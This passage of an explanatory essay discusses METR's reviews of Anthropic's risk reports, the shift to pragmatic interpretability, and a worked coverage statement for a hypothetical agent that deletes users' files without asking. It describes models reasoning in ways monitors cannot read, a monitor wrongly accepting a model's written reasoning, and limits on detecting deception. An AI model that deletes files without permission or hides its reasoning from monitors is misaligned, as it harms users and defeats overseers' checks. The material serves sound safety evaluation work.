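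METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than their training or the safeguards around them. They judged that the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

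METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

METR and Anthropic therefore reached the same rating but trusted the evidence to different degrees. The difference matters for the next model, because the argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm becomes less convincing as capability grows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that this could happen soon. The November review covers the risks from AI that speeds up AI research, and METR had much more access to internal data for it. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning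 threshold. If developers can no longer rely on limited capability, they will need much better evidence about a model's tendencies or its safeguards.

### Full understanding or tools that prove useful

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from aiming for complete understanding, although that is an obvious response if a clean result is weak because of low coverage.

At Google DeepMind, Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured their progress by how well the features reproduced a model's activity. They later concluded that they did not know what a lower error meant in practice, or how low it needed to be. They learned more from proxy tasks, practical tests that stand in for a safety goal. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false.

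Nanda's team now chooses problems that seem important for safety and uses the simplest method that works. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites the Sonnet 4.5 case as one where simple steering did better than more complex methods. The team considers near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, but it doesn't rule it out and doesn't want others to stop trying.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it needs to investigate incidents and partly because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude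 models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Critics worry that judging tools by their immediate use will discourage research aimed at understanding models. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that tools that look inside a model need extra resources, yet compete on the same measures as methods that don't. Work then survives if it improves those measures, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter added that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so researchers who must justify their work in advance may miss the largest advances. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller steps, which could substantially reduce the risk from AI without solving the whole problem.

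Most proxy tasks test a tool on a problem someone already knows about, which limits their value to a reviewer. Success shows that the tool can find problems of that kind, which is what an incident investigation needs. It is weak evidence that the tool can find problems nobody has noticed, unless the task also counts misses, as the auditing game with planted objectives did. Even then, researchers can only plant causes they have thought of, which is the best argument for continuing to seek a fuller understanding of the model.

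Researchers are still working toward a fuller understanding of models. *Reverse engineering*, an overview of that research, estimates that it occupies the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers. One critique it lists is Neel Nanda's 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which argues that current tools make too many errors to be highly reliable, and that finding no sign of deception can't show that there is none. But other methods also have serious weaknesses, so Nanda recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

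Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a readout and a monitor each miss 30% of problems, together they miss 9% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same problems. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning made a mistake that anyone reading the same transcript could have made, so a second check adds more when it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

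Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful than Nanda about reading models thoroughly. In a 2025 essay, he says that understanding what models are thinking is of overriding importance, and points out that for decades people assumed neural networks were impossible to read. He set a goal of having tools that reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Nick Cammarata is also more hopeful than Nanda in his October 2026 essay for Goodfire.

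The history Amodei describes is a good reason not to declare full understanding impossible. But a tool that detects most problems still misses some, and the most complete attempts so far, such as parameter decomposition, leave large parts of even small models unexplained. People who have to decide on a release this year can't wait for the dispute to end, but they can state what their evidence covers.

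### A coverage statement for the file-deleting agent

Suppose a developer wants to release a new version of the agent. It moves deleted files to a bin, from which users can restore them for 30 days. Reviewers had found two routes that led an earlier version to delete files without asking, and the developer has disabled both. An automated check also reads the agent's internal activity at each deletion and looks for causes other than the user's request. The reviewers' statement might look like this:

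| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisions in scope | Whether to delete a file and whether to ask first, in ordinary office work; deliberate attacks are out of scope |
| Sampling | 3,000 independent runs chosen at random, with one deletion from each; 400 more runs designed to tempt the agent to delete without asking |
| Share unread | Reviewers traced 200 deletions and understood 50 of the graphs; in those 50, a median of 60% of the influence started in error nodes |
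| Removals tried | With both known routes disabled, the agent still deleted files without asking in 12 of the 400 tempting runs |
| Recall on planted causes | The check flagged 24 of 40 deletions, each from a different copy of the agent with a planted habit; that is 60%, but the true recall could be as low as 46% |
| Upper limit on misses | The check flagged none of the 3,000 ordinary deletions, so hidden causes like the planted ones account for at most 0.22% |
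| Conclusion allowed | Such causes are rare in ordinary work; no conclusion about attacks or other kinds of cause; not ready for release |

The sampling rule gives 0.1% for 3,000 runs, and dividing this by the lowest plausible recall, 0.46, gives 0.22%. The 0.1% and the 0.46 are both 95% limits, so the reviewers can have at least 90% confidence in the result.

The entry on removals should stop the release. The agent still does what the developer tried to prevent, so at least one more route exists. The clean result on 3,000 ordinary deletions doesn't outweigh that, because some users will eventually create the same conditions by accident, for example with a nearly full disk and a vague request to tidy up. After the developer fixes the problem, the reviewers should repeat the test with new tempting runs, because the fix may work only on the old ones.

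The 60% of influence that starts in error nodes should not stop the release by itself. It would be a serious gap if the reviewers were using the graphs to show that the agent has no hidden habits, but their 0.22% limit comes from the random sample and the planted causes. At that limit, a million ordinary deletions could include about 2,200 with a hidden cause, and users would have 30 days to restore those files. If the developer later lets the agent delete files permanently, those losses would be irreversible, and the reviewers would need stronger evidence before approving the change.
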